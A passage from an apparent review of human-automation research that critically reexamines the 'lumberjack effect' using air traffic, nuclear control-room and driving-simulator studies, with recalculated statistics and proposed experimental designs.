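The procedure may also have reduced the harm. Every three minutes the simulation paused while participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task. The aircraft stayed on the screen, and there was no time limit for answering. Both groups therefore had regular chances to look over the traffic, and the question about trust may have reminded them that the aid could fail. Real controllers get no such pauses. Without them, people with the higher-DOA aid might have fallen further behind.

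The experiment used the ratings to test whether people's state could predict how well they would take over. People later resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported more workload or fatigue than usual for them, but more when they reported more trust in the automation than usual. A simple account of complacency would predict the opposite effect of trust, and in an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues with the same higher-DOA aid, a rise in trust was associated with slower responses.

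These relationships did not differ between the two aids. Workload, fatigue or trust could still be a mediator, because a state can predict recovery equally well in both groups but be higher in one of them. To attribute the slower responses to one of these states, the researchers would have to show that the higher-DOA aid changed it in the harmful direction and that this change accounts for the delay. Workload is an unlikely mediator, since they expected the higher-DOA aid to reduce it, and lower workload was associated with better recovery.

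## Licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator

The students in the capsule and air traffic experiments had learned their tasks only hours or days before an aid failed. Operators with years of control-room experience know the process much better and may not lose track of it as easily when a machine does more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant it controls. Situation awareness (SA) rose with the degree of automation (DOA), and DOA had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

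Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. There were several objections, including one from Wickens and colleagues that only a plant valve had failed. The argument lasted until 2024 and widened into a dispute about what counts as an automation failure.

### A relief valve that stayed open

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe their work as a reanalysis of data from a 2002 experiment, which took place long before the dispute. The original team ran the experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, and did not design it to test the lumberjack effect.

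Nuclear crews follow written procedures step by step. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen and can automate some of the work of following them. Eight crews each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) gave the fullest account of the scenario. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve closed as expected. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then activated the relief system, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which reopened the faulty valve.

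This scenario had four variants, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump. The experimenters randomly paired the variants with the four degrees of automation.

| Measure | F(3,63) | As DOA rose |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | not significant | no clear change |
| Task performance | not significant | no clear change |
| Workload | not significant | no clear change |
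| Situation awareness | 2.68 | improved |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | 14.69 | got worse |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulties | 5.12 | got worse |

With more automation, the operators felt less in control, but their performance did not measurably decline and their SA score rose. Each side of the dispute gives most weight to a different part of this table.

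### How strong is the increase in awareness?

Skraaning and Jamieson describe the situation awareness result as a linear effect with p = .01 that accounts for 30 percent of the variation. The overall test gives a weaker result, with an F of 2.68, which corresponds to a p of about .05 and about 11 percent of the variation. The 30 percent comes from a separate test of whether scores rise steadily from one degree of automation to the next, which compares the average rise with how much the rise varied between operators. That test is sensible because the lumberjack effect predicts a steady fall, but its result does not mean that automation accounted for 30 percent of the differences in awareness.

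Both tests also seem to count individual operators as independent. The 63 degrees of freedom imply 22 operators, although there were only eight crews, and the members of a crew had just worked through the same scenario together. If they all gave the same answers, the experiment would contain eight independent results, and a trend with the same 30 percent share would have a p of about .13. The members of a crew probably agreed only in part, so the real strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures. (These are recalculations from the published statistics.)

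The random pairing of variants and degrees adds some uncertainty. If the experimenters drew a new pairing for each crew, the chance that a given variant was paired with a given degree in at least four of the eight crews is about 11 percent. There are 16 such combinations, so one or two are likely to have occurred that often. Jamieson and Skraaning defend their SA measure partly by pointing out that it responds to differences between scenarios, so an easier variant could have raised the score for whichever degree it was paired with.

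The measure has drawn more criticism than the statistics. After each scenario, the operators rated from 1 to 6 how important various process parameters had been to what happened. Experts had rated the same parameters in advance. The team first tried subtracting one rating from the other, found the result misleading, and then recorded only whether the operator and expert agreed.

Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. But the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation, and their general knowledge must have stayed the same apart from what they learned along the way. Something about the more automated conditions seems to have helped them give the experts' answers.

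The increase may not reflect better awareness of the plant. A system that automates a procedure has to check certain values before moving to the next step, and if it displays those checks, operators could learn from the screen which parameters matter. The display would then have caused the increase. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by showing the same checks in the manual condition.

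Endsley argued that operators may have worked out what had gone wrong by the end of a scenario, so their answers could reflect hindsight rather than what they knew when the valve stuck. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the valve caused trouble throughout the scenario and that experienced operators keep a running memory of events. This makes the answers more likely to be accurate about the scenario as a whole, but no more informative about the first minutes of the failure, because a crew that was slow to understand the fault could still score well an hour later.

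Shayne Loft, a member of the Australian group that ran the submarine experiments, described the disagreement as one about what SA means. SA can mean knowledge that people can report, which researchers usually measure by freezing the simulation and asking questions, or it can mean knowing where to look and what to do while using the displays. Skraaning and Jamieson say their questionnaire was a pragmatic attempt to combine the two meanings without interrupting the crews. It grew out of an earlier Halden method that tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of the display.

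Scores from the eye-tracking method had correlated with those from a conventional freeze questionnaire in two studies (r = −.52 and −.53). The correlations are negative presumably because the two scales run in opposite directions. Each method accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, and the correlations don't apply to the questionnaire that replaced the eye-tracking method.

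Skraaning and Jamieson have a good answer to the charge that their measure falls below the field's standards. The meta-analysis that supports the lumberjack effect accepted indirect evidence of SA, and even treated following wrong advice as a loss of it. They are also right to reject Endsley's objection that the SA result is doubtful because the confidence intervals for the four degrees of automation overlapped. When the same people take part in every condition, overlap is weak evidence about whether the conditions differ. For example, if three operators score 40, 60 and 80 percent with little automation and 50, 70 and 90 percent with more, the intervals around the two averages overlap widely even though every operator gained ten points.

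The questionnaire results are a reason to doubt that situation awareness fell sharply as the procedures became more automated. They are weaker evidence that it rose, and almost no evidence of whether operators knew the state of the plant when they needed to act.

### Eight crews and no routine measure

The null results for failure performance may reflect the small sample of eight crews. In a simple comparison of two degrees of automation, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences between the two degrees. A delay that mattered for safety could easily be smaller than that.

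Wickens and colleagues argued that anyone who claims an effect is absent should show that the experiment could have detected it. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that their statistical power may have been "on the weaker side". In *The Harder They Fall?*, they added equivalent data from two more test scenarios. This raised power to .94, but the effects of degree of automation on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70).

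This is the best evidence in their favour, and Endsley's later critique did not discuss it. A power of .94 is calculated for an assumed effect size, so smaller effects remain possible. But the extended data would probably have shown a large loss of performance.

Endsley also suspected that the crews were no longer surprised after the first stuck valve, since every scenario contained one. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews found it and others did not, and those that found it did not always apply it promptly in later scenarios. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but the crews could still have expected a valve to stick. The reply also strengthens another objection, because large differences between crews make any effect of automation harder to detect.

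The order of conditions could also have affected the results. The experimenters randomised it, which prevents systematic bias but can leave the orders unevenly distributed among eight crews. Skraaning and Jamieson concede that a stricter scheme, such as a Latin square, would have been good practice. A Latin square would have put each degree of automation first, second, third and last equally often.

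Their answer to another of Endsley's points is more convincing. She thought the operators had no competing tasks that might have made them complacent. Skraaning and Jamieson call this "grossly incorrect", because operators in a full-scope simulator watch for deviations across the plant and deal with several problems at once. The competing work arose naturally from the scenario, as it does in a real control room, rather than from an artificial side task.

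The lack of a routine measure is a harder objection to answer. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better performance when automation works and worse performance when it fails, and this experiment measured only performance under failure. Without evidence that the more automated procedures helped when everything worked, the four conditions may have differed too little to produce either a benefit or a harm.

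A related experiment from the same period, run in a French simulator, partly fills the gap. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures during normal operation (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014), and the level of automation had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. But the degrees of freedom imply only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also report that most of them were engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. Their summary table nevertheless lists the participants as licensed operators.

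The same table lists a tau of 0 for routine performance in the main nuclear experiment, although according to the published article the experiment did not measure routine performance. The value presumably belongs under failure performance. The table also lists a tau of 1 for SA. Under the meta-analysis's ranking rule, a tau of 1 would require all four degrees of automation to differ significantly from each other, which is very unlikely when the overall test only just reaches p = .05. A reader who compared these two values with the pooled results would think the experiment contradicts the lumberjack effect more directly than it does.

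### What the operators thought

As the procedures became more automated, operators rated their cooperation with the system much lower. This is the strongest statistical result in the experiment, though Jamieson and Skraaning play it down. It would remain statistically significant even if each crew counted as a single observation (p of about .01), while the result for ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties would not (p of about .2).

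Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because the questions were about the problem under study, and Loft agrees. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the lumberjack effect predicts what operators do and know, not how they feel about the automation. They add that the ratings may reflect unfamiliarity with a new kind of system, a dislike of automation, or the experimenters' influence.

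Unfamiliarity is a plausible confound. The most automated condition, in which a computer did nearly all of the procedure, was probably also the least familiar to operators who had spent years going through procedures themselves. Their ratings might have improved after a month of use. Alternatively, operators might be right that they were losing track of the procedure, and might have compensated by working harder or relying on each other, which could leave response times unchanged. Greater effort should have raised the workload ratings, however, and these did not change significantly.

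The ratings could also point to problems that would appear only in harder scenarios. If so, they would be useful to a designer, who could ask the operators what they had found difficult. But an experiment that finds a difference in ratings without a difference in behaviour gives only weak support for the lumberjack effect.

### Do findings with students carry over?

Jamieson and Skraaning also make a broader argument about which evidence should guide the design of complex systems. They point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students, and they doubt that a large plant is just a bigger version of a laboratory task. A plant's parts interact in ways nobody fully predicts, and its operators have knowledge a student cannot learn in an afternoon.

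The four studies differ widely in how close they come to professional work:

- Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had military personnel route unmanned aircraft, which was not their area of expertise. More automation made routine performance worse, with a tau of −.82.
- Cummings and Mitchell (2007) gave active-duty personnel a task set in an imagined future, which overlapped only partly with their expertise. Both of its values are 0.
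- Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator. All six values are 0.
- The fourth is the icing experiment with airline pilots, whose only value is +1 for routine performance.

For routine work, these four values average about .05, while the other twelve studies in the pool average about .66 (recalculated from the published mean). This large gap is weak evidence of a difference between professionals and students, because the four values include one near each end of the scale, so their average means little. A value of 0 may also only reflect a small sample, because the ranking counts nonsignificant differences as ties. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition.

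Endsley drew the opposite conclusion from the same studies. The air traffic controllers did better with their aid than without it when it worked, and somewhat worse with it when it was unreliable, though the second difference was not significant (p = .14). She saw a similar trend in the other two studies. Because the trends are in the expected direction, it is fair not to treat these studies as evidence against the lumberjack effect, but the trends are too uncertain to support it. The controller study also compared having an aid with not having one, so it cannot show whether a higher DOA would have made performance worse.

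Only the study with controllers, out of the four, has a value for performance after the automation was withdrawn. The pooled evidence that professionals avoid the harm described by the lumberjack effect was therefore a single nonsignificant result. The nuclear experiment added a different kind of result about failures.

Two other Halden studies influenced Jamieson and Skraaning's view. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when an operator might have been out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, compared them with 127 others, and had process experts examine the 17. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance did not occur. But the automation was always at a high level, so the study could not show whether operators would have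 coped better with less automation.

The other study, from 1998, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of automation in a realistic plant. To get scenarios with high and low levels of automation, the researchers chose different events in which the plant's automatic systems did more or less of the work. They deliberately let automation vary with the scenario because they believed separating the two would make the task artificial. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the experts' classification of the scenarios by measuring how often each automatic device was active, how long it ran, and how much the operators did by hand. They could get almost any ranking of the six scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

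They drew the pessimistic conclusion that automation and task may be inseparable in real work. If so, the effect of DOA may not be a single quantity that a designer could look up. The 1998 comparison would still be confounded, because any difference between high and low automation could have come from the events themselves. The 2002 experiment avoided this problem by using the same kind of event at every degree of automation, which suggests that researchers can separate automation from task, at least for a single procedure.

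Evidence from the nuclear industry is also mixed. Tao (2021) found that emergency procedures with a high level of automation improved performance and lowered mental workload but reduced situation awareness. This is the usual laboratory pattern, but the effect on situation awareness is the opposite of the Halden result. So the nuclear setting alone does not seem to prevent a loss of awareness. The two experiments probably measured awareness differently, which may explain more of the disagreement than the choice of participants.

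Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the lumberjack effect holds in real work remains an open question, but note that accident reports often mention a loss of awareness. Such reports show that experienced people can lose track of an automated system, but they can't show that more automation makes this more likely, because they leave out the flights and shifts on which crews used the same automation and coped.

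More broadly, Endsley argues that the lumberjack effect only raises the probability of trouble, and that features such as a clear display can reduce or remove it. Skraaning and Jamieson object that the effect, as its proponents state it, applies to automation in general, and that it cannot be tested if each null result is explained by some special feature. Both points have some merit. A few null results cannot refute a claim about probabilities, but a claim that depends on the display, the task and the training is much less useful to a designer than a simple one about automation in general.

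The suggestion that a good display hid the effect at Halden is also open to doubt. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. They could not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out procedures, which is closer to what the crews in the 2002 experiment used.

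### Whether a stuck valve is an automation failure

The objection about the valve matters most for interpreting the null results. If the stuck valve was purely a process fault, it is not surprising that a higher degree of automation caused no harm.

Skraaning and Jamieson report, however, that when the valve failed to close, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met and the automation could not continue. The operators had to deal with the problem themselves. For them, this was partly a withdrawal of the automation, although the system had not broken down and its failure to advance pointed to something wrong. Endsley, who agreed with most of the other objections, accepted the stuck valve as a realistic example of how automation fails.

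When a fault stops the automation, the crew may notice the problem sooner but take longer to find a remedy. Suppose a crew working manually takes 60 seconds to notice that a valve is still open and another 90 seconds to work out the remedy. With automated procedures, the halt alerts the crew after 20 seconds, but the crew needs another 130 seconds to find the remedy because it has followed the procedure less closely. Both crews take 150 seconds, so an experiment that recorded only the total would find no effect of the degree of automation, even though the crew using automation understood the situation less well. Recording the two times separately would reveal this.

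The disagreement about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of automation failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. Elementary failures are isolated losses of a function, such as when a control program or power supply fails. In systemic failures, the automation may do what its designers intended, but faulty sensors, hidden flaws in its logic or conditions outside its design cause problems. Breakdowns of human–automation interaction result from designs that people cannot follow, such as one in which the mode changes without notice. A separate group covers mistakes by people and organisations, including poor training.

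A narrow definition tends to exclude systemic failures. The Boeing 747 autopilot that masked a failing engine would be an example. The stuck relief valve is also closest to this category, but it was a mild case because the procedure system stopped when a condition was not met. If the system had received a false signal and reported the valve as closed, it would have given the crew wrong advice about the same fault.

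Loft asked how some of the categories differ, since low reliability and misleading support seem to fit more than one. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they group failures by how they arise, and that failures from different categories may affect an operator in much the same way. Grouping failures this way is reasonable for building realistic scenarios, but what the operator sees and has to do matters more for comparing experiments on DOA.

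Endsley complained that there was no evidence that the categories affect human performance differently. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded the point and said that new Halden studies were testing operators' responses to systemic failures. Until such results exist, the classification is a list of situations to test, and it cannot explain why the nuclear experiment's results differed from those of the others.

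Some commentators wanted an even broader definition of automation failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson sympathised but feared that a definition covering every bad outcome would be useless to experimenters, who have to decide exactly what goes wrong in a scenario.

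Kanaan and Donmez contributed to the exchange by reviewing 164 studies of automated driving and, as Skraaning and Jamieson report, matching 93 failure events to the classification. Eighty-two events involved interaction breakdowns, specifically unexpected or hidden modes of operation. Twenty-two involved takeovers that elementary failures could have caused, and only two were systemic. The total exceeds 93 because the categories overlap. Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested that researchers almost always simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of function. The count contradicts this, since interaction breakdowns were the most common, but it supports their complaint that experiments use too few kinds of failure.

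The nuclear experiment differed from most studies in its participants, simulator and type of failure, so the type of failure is a confound when people compare it with the rest. Jamieson and Skraaning attribute the missing lumberjack effect to the complex setting and the experienced crews, but an experiment with students and a stuck valve might have produced the same null result. To compare professionals and students fairly, researchers would have to give both groups the same type of failure.

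The nuclear experiment is useful evidence about process faults of this sort. Licensed crews faced a realistic fault with other problems developing around it, and more automated procedures did not make them much slower or less effective. That is somewhat reassuring for a plant considering such a system for routine tests, provided the system stops when it should. But the crews never had to notice that the procedure system was displaying false information, or work out which steps it had already completed after losing it halfway through a reactor shutdown.

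## Driving simulators and the tasks drivers take up

The nuclear crews always had the rest of the plant to watch, whatever the procedure system was doing. A driver whose car steers and brakes by itself has much less to do, and may pick up a phone. Experimenters influence how drivers use this spare attention by telling them to watch the road, giving them another task, or letting them do as they like. If the instructions vary between conditions or studies, they can produce differences that look like effects of the degree of automation (DOA).

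### What drivers do when the car steers

In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed experiments on three ways of driving. With manual control, the driver does everything. Adaptive cruise control maintains the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, while the driver steers. Highly automated driving controls both speed and steering.

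| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on an in-car display (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

The workload figures come from 32 studies and the display figures from 12. All 15 studies that compared highly automated driving with manual driving found lower workload with automation.

But the size of the drop varies a lot. Six of those 15 studies come from one line of research, co-written by one of the review's authors, in which people compared figures on a display as they drove. Workload fell from about 61 to 15 in those six studies, but only from about 38 to 28 in the other nine. (These are recalculations from the review's table.) Some of the nine also gave people something else to do, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate driving with another task from driving without one.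 But it suggests that much of the reduction in workload depends on what else the experimenter asks drivers to do.

According to the review, cruise control and highly automated driving differ because people who steer have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds, which leaves little time to look elsewhere. Automating only the steering should then free more attention than automating only the speed, and it did in two simulator experiments. In one, drivers completed 143 display tasks with automated steering and 85 with cruise control. In the other, they spent 18 percent of their time on a DVD player with automated steering and 4 percent with cruise control. A German government classification puts both systems in the same category, driver assistance, and the postulates used to rank DOA don't determine which is higher. An experimenter who treated them as equivalent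 would miss a large difference in how free the driver is to look away.

The same kind of automation can raise or lower situation awareness (SA). When 12 people in a military convoy had to spot as many objects as possible, they found 47 percent with automated following and 39 percent when driving by hand. In a simulator study where visual tasks took drivers' eyes off the road, drivers noticed sheep and police cars at the roadside 63 percent of the time with automation and 77 percent without. De Winter and colleagues conclude that automation can improve SA when drivers are motivated or instructed to look around, and that it reduces SA when they do something unrelated to driving. The improvement in the convoy may be narrow, because people were asked to look for barrels and traffic cones, and someone can find more of those without having a better idea of what the vehicle ahead is about to do.

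Drivers who are free to take up other tasks tend to do so more when the car is highly automated. Carsten and colleagues (2012) found that people used a DVD player for 32.5 percent of the time in highly automated driving, 4.0 percent with cruise control and 2.6 percent with manual control. Everyone drove manually first and with high automation last, so some of the difference may come from growing boredom or familiarity with the simulator. In a test-track study, six of 12 people texted or emailed in a highly automated car, against one or two of 12 with cruise control, but the highly automated drives lasted about twice as long. Neither flaw is likely to explain differences this large.

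The review counts the tasks that drivers take up as evidence about situation awareness (SA). A driver watching a film probably knows less about the traffic, but taking up the film is better treated as a mediator between automation and SA, because counting it as lost SA assumes a link that an experiment should test.

### Partial automation, which still needs watching

Many cars now have partial automation, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

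| Outcome | Independent samples | With partial automation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower |
| Looking away from driving-related areas | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing other tasks | 10 | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |

So drivers looked away more, although on average they had no more spare capacity than in manual driving. The workload result looks very different from the 2014 review's, but the two reviews pooled different data. The earlier one averaged workload from questionnaires alone and included systems that don't need constant supervision. Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires with heart rate, brain activity and reaction times.

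Vasta and Biondi also tested whether features of the studies changed the results, and found that the type of workload measure did. Questionnaires pointed to lower workload with automation (0.23, not significant), physiological measures showed no difference, and reaction-time tests pointed to slightly higher workload (0.13). They acknowledge that slow reactions are ambiguous, because a bored driver can react as slowly as an overloaded one.

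Because the questionnaire results varied so much, an exploratory analysis compared studies that gave drivers another task with studies that did not. Automation lowered reported workload by 0.58 in the five studies that gave another task in both modes, while the difference was 0.06 in the 12 studies without one. The analysis covered few studies (p = .038), but its result fits the split in the 2014 review. Automation seems to make driving feel easier mainly when drivers have something else to do.

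The increase in other tasks was 0.76 in the three simulator samples and a nonsignificant 0.11 in the seven samples from real roads. Real danger may restrain drivers, but so may the study conditions, since only two of the studies let people drive naturally. In the others, researchers monitored the drivers or restricted devices such as phones. In two studies, only drivers who had used partial automation before did more of other tasks when it was on, so experiments with newcomers may underestimate how often owners do other tasks.

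Neither age nor whether the same people drove in both modes made a detectable difference to any outcome. Samples with more men showed a somewhat larger increase in looking away. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias for workload and other tasks, but not for glances, which makes the glance result the most reliable of the three. None of these outcomes measures what happens when the automation fails, so estimates of the harm from looking away have to come from other experiments.

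### Two levels, one task, and a failure

de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, gave drivers the same extra task at every level of automation. Diamonds on either side of the view ahead occasionally turned into triangles, and drivers had to press the matching button. The instructions were that driving came first and that they should do the task only if it did not affect their driving. Failures or other events that required them to act came about once every three minutes.

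In the first of two simulator experiments, 24 people each drove with four levels of automation. The most useful comparison is between a car that controlled speed and steering throughout and one that did so only around junctions. At two junctions in each drive, the car slowed to 11 km/h for a red light, and the automation then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the light. Unless the driver braked, the car would roll through the light in roughly four to six and a half seconds. Eight people ran a red light at least once with continuous automation, and ten did with automation only around junctions. Driving by hand between junctions evidently didn't protect them much, although a sample this small could hide a moderate benefit.

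The same experiment also contains an avoidable confound. When the automation worked only at junctions, drivers took about 4.5 seconds to brake for a Dalmatian walking into the road, significantly longer than the 3.7 to 3.8 seconds they took to brake for a pedestrian at the other levels. People may brake later for a dog than for a person, whatever the level of automation.

In the second experiment, 27 other people followed a car that suddenly braked hard from 50 km/h. The automation switched off at that moment.

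| | Manual | Cruise control | Automated steering | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the car ahead | 40 m | 23 m | 41 m | 21 m |
| Mean time to start braking | 1.53 s | 1.29 s | 1.79 s | 1.01 s |
| Collisions | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

People who controlled their own speed left about twice as much room, so they could wait longer before reacting. This extra room, and not an effect of automation on drivers' quickness, may explain why manual drivers reacted about half a second later than highly automated drivers. Assuming everyone was travelling at 50 km/h, we calculate from the published average gaps and reaction times that a manual driver could stop safely by braking at about 3 m/s², while a highly automated driver needed about 4.6 m/s² despite reacting sooner. The manual condition also had a manual gearbox, unlike the other three.

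Cruise control and highly automated driving make a better comparison, because the gap, gearbox and event were nearly the same. All five collisions happened with cruise control, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts more trouble with highly automated driving. A test on the collisions alone gives p ≈ .06, so the advantage of high automation is uncertain, but there is no sign of harm.

This result probably reflects the task more than highly automated cars in general. The triangles appeared on the screen showing the road, so drivers who watched for them were also facing the car ahead. They could give the attention freed from steering to the triangles and the traffic at once. Drivers watching a film on a tablet would have had to look away from the road. Events also came every three minutes, which left drivers little time to become complacent.

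Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*. They compared cruise control with highly automated driving in 36 people, using failures in which the car braked too little or not at all, with no warning at either level of automation. According to the 2014 review, drivers passed the point at which a collision was unavoidable in 43 percent of cases with high automation and 22 percent with cruise control.

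The review also reports that Strand and colleagues told drivers in the highly automated condition to keep their hands on the wheel. Another experiment found that drivers reacted more slowly when they let go, so this instruction makes the two levels of automation more alike and better isolates the effect of automated steering. But the experiment may underestimate the total effect of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

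The collision figures may count events or leave some people out, because each group had 18 people and no whole number out of 18 rounds to 43 percent. If the figures correspond to about eight drivers in one group and four in the other, the difference has a p of about .29. Strand and colleagues conclude that performance gets worse as automation increases. The direction of the difference supports this, but collisions alone would be weak evidence.

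Practice can easily have a larger effect than the level of automation. The 2014 review describes an experiment by Young (2000) in which the automation failed without a clear warning just as the car ahead braked. Of 44 drivers, 27 responded when using cruise control and 25 when using highly automated driving. Counted by trial, 16 responded to the first failure and 36 to the second, a far larger difference. Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, found much slower braking under two levels of automation than in manual driving, but their manual figures came from earlier data, so the difference may partly reflect other changes between the experiments.

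### Warnings and time to react

In one experiment in the 2014 review, the automation failed two seconds before a curve, and all five drivers left the road even though a warning sounded at that moment. In another, inattentive drivers had five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle and avoided it. If a highly automated car warns its driver in advance and a simpler one doesn't, comparing the two can hide or even reverse a harmful effect of the degree of automation.

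Warnings may also explain why some studies of cruise control disagree. In an experiment with 60 drivers reported by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, cruise control with warnings did not make severe braking situations more dangerous. In an earlier experiment without warnings, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead. But the failures also differed, because the cruise control accelerated by mistake in the earlier experiment and reached the limit of its braking in the later one. A simulator experiment by FHWA, the US highway agency, varied warnings and automated braking separately and found that drivers avoided more crashes only when they had both. An experiment that always combined the two couldn't have shown that both were needed.

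The time available to react and the severity of the failure are easier to equalise between two levels of automation than between automated and manual driving, because the machine sets the following distance at both levels. Matching that distance in manual driving means forcing drivers to follow more closely than they would choose, which introduces another difference between the conditions.

### Three instructions, three different questions

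Suppose drivers who are watching the road respond in time to 90 percent of failures with cruise control, and to 95 percent with highly automated driving because they don't also have to steer. Drivers who are looking away respond in time to 50 percent of failures with either system. When free to choose, drivers look away 10 percent of the time with cruise control and 60 percent with high automation. An experimenter can forbid looking away, impose a task that takes drivers' eyes off the road 40 percent of the time, or let them choose.

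| Instruction | Cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | 90% | 95% |
| Do a task that takes 40 percent of the time | 74% | 77% |
| Do as you like | 86% | 68% |

The cars and drivers are the same in all three rows. High automation helps in two of them and does considerable harm in the third, and all three results are correct.

Forbidding other tasks lets an experiment show how automation affects drivers who keep paying attention. This is the right way to test Endsley and Kiris's proposal that passive monitoring by itself harms SA. However, the instruction doesn't guarantee attention. In one study in the 2014 review, drivers took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with high automation and 1.06 seconds when driving manually, and many complained of drowsiness after sessions of only about ten minutes.

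Imposing a task on drivers shows how well they cope at each level of automation when something competes for their attention. The task has to compete equally at every level, and giving everyone the same task doesn't ensure that. When drivers could set their own pace, they completed more than twice as many display tasks with high automation as when driving manually, so they may also have spent much longer looking at the display. A task that arrives at a fixed rate is better, though drivers can still ignore it when they are busy steering.

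Letting drivers choose their own tasks measures the total effect of the degree of automation, including what they do with the attention it frees. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road needs this estimate. It is also the estimate that depends most on the setting, because drivers can't watch a film if the experimenter hasn't provided one, and they may behave better with a researcher in the passenger seat.

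Giving only the automated group a non-driving task is an avoidable confound, and Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that did so. It is less clear whether permission to look away from the road is a confound, because that depends on what the experiment compares. If a manufacturer sells one car as needing constant supervision and another as letting the driver read, the permission is part of the product, and an experiment comparing the two cars should keep that difference. An experiment on automated steering alone should give both groups the same permission.

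Even in experiments that let drivers choose their tasks, the researchers usually decide when the automation is on. Cooper and colleagues (2023), whose study appears in the 2025 meta-analysis, followed 30 drivers on real roads for six to eight weeks. The drivers did fewer non-driving tasks when they could choose whether to use the automation than when the researchers told them to use it or told them not to.

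## What a clean manipulation would need

The same two cars gave three different results depending on what drivers were allowed to do, so experimenters have to decide which effect they want to measure before they decide what to hold constant. If they want to learn whether people cope worse with a failed aid because it had been doing more of their job, the capsule study is a good starting point, since its three aids shared the same diagnosis, faults and raw readings. A new experiment could keep that study's simulator, training and side tasks, and remove the remaining differences between the aids.

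### Six aids in place of three

The capsule aids differ only in how many stages they cover. Each names a single fault, so the study can't show what happens when an aid does less within a stage. An experiment with six aids could vary the stage and the level of automation separately.

| Stages covered | Lower level: offers two options | Higher level: picks one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Shows two possible faults | Shows the same two and marks one as its diagnosis |
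| Diagnosis and recommendation | Adds a repair plan for each fault | Adds both plans and marks one as its recommendation |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | Carries out whichever plan the operator picks | Carries out the marked plan once the operator confirms it |

Moving down a column adds a stage, and moving across a row raises the level while keeping the same options on the screen. In the targeting experiment, by contrast, the higher-level aids also showed fewer options. Some pairs still can't be ordered, such as the higher-level diagnosing aid and the lower-level recommending aid, so the analysis shouldn't put all the aids in a single ranking.

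Both executing aids wait for the operator's consent, so the form of consent does not vary with the stage of automation, but the results would not apply to aids that act without consent. The display is also slightly unrealistic, because a commercial aid would rarely show the diagnosis it had rejected, and seeing it may make people more doubtful than they would be at work.

### Making the same cases go wrong

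Two aids can be right equally often and still make different kinds of errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines with an aid that had two versions, both right on 83 percent of trials. In every 100 trials, one version raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the other raised 12 false alarms and missed 5. The experimenters varied the mix of errors on purpose, but someone who matched aids only on percent correct could introduce the same kind of difference by accident.

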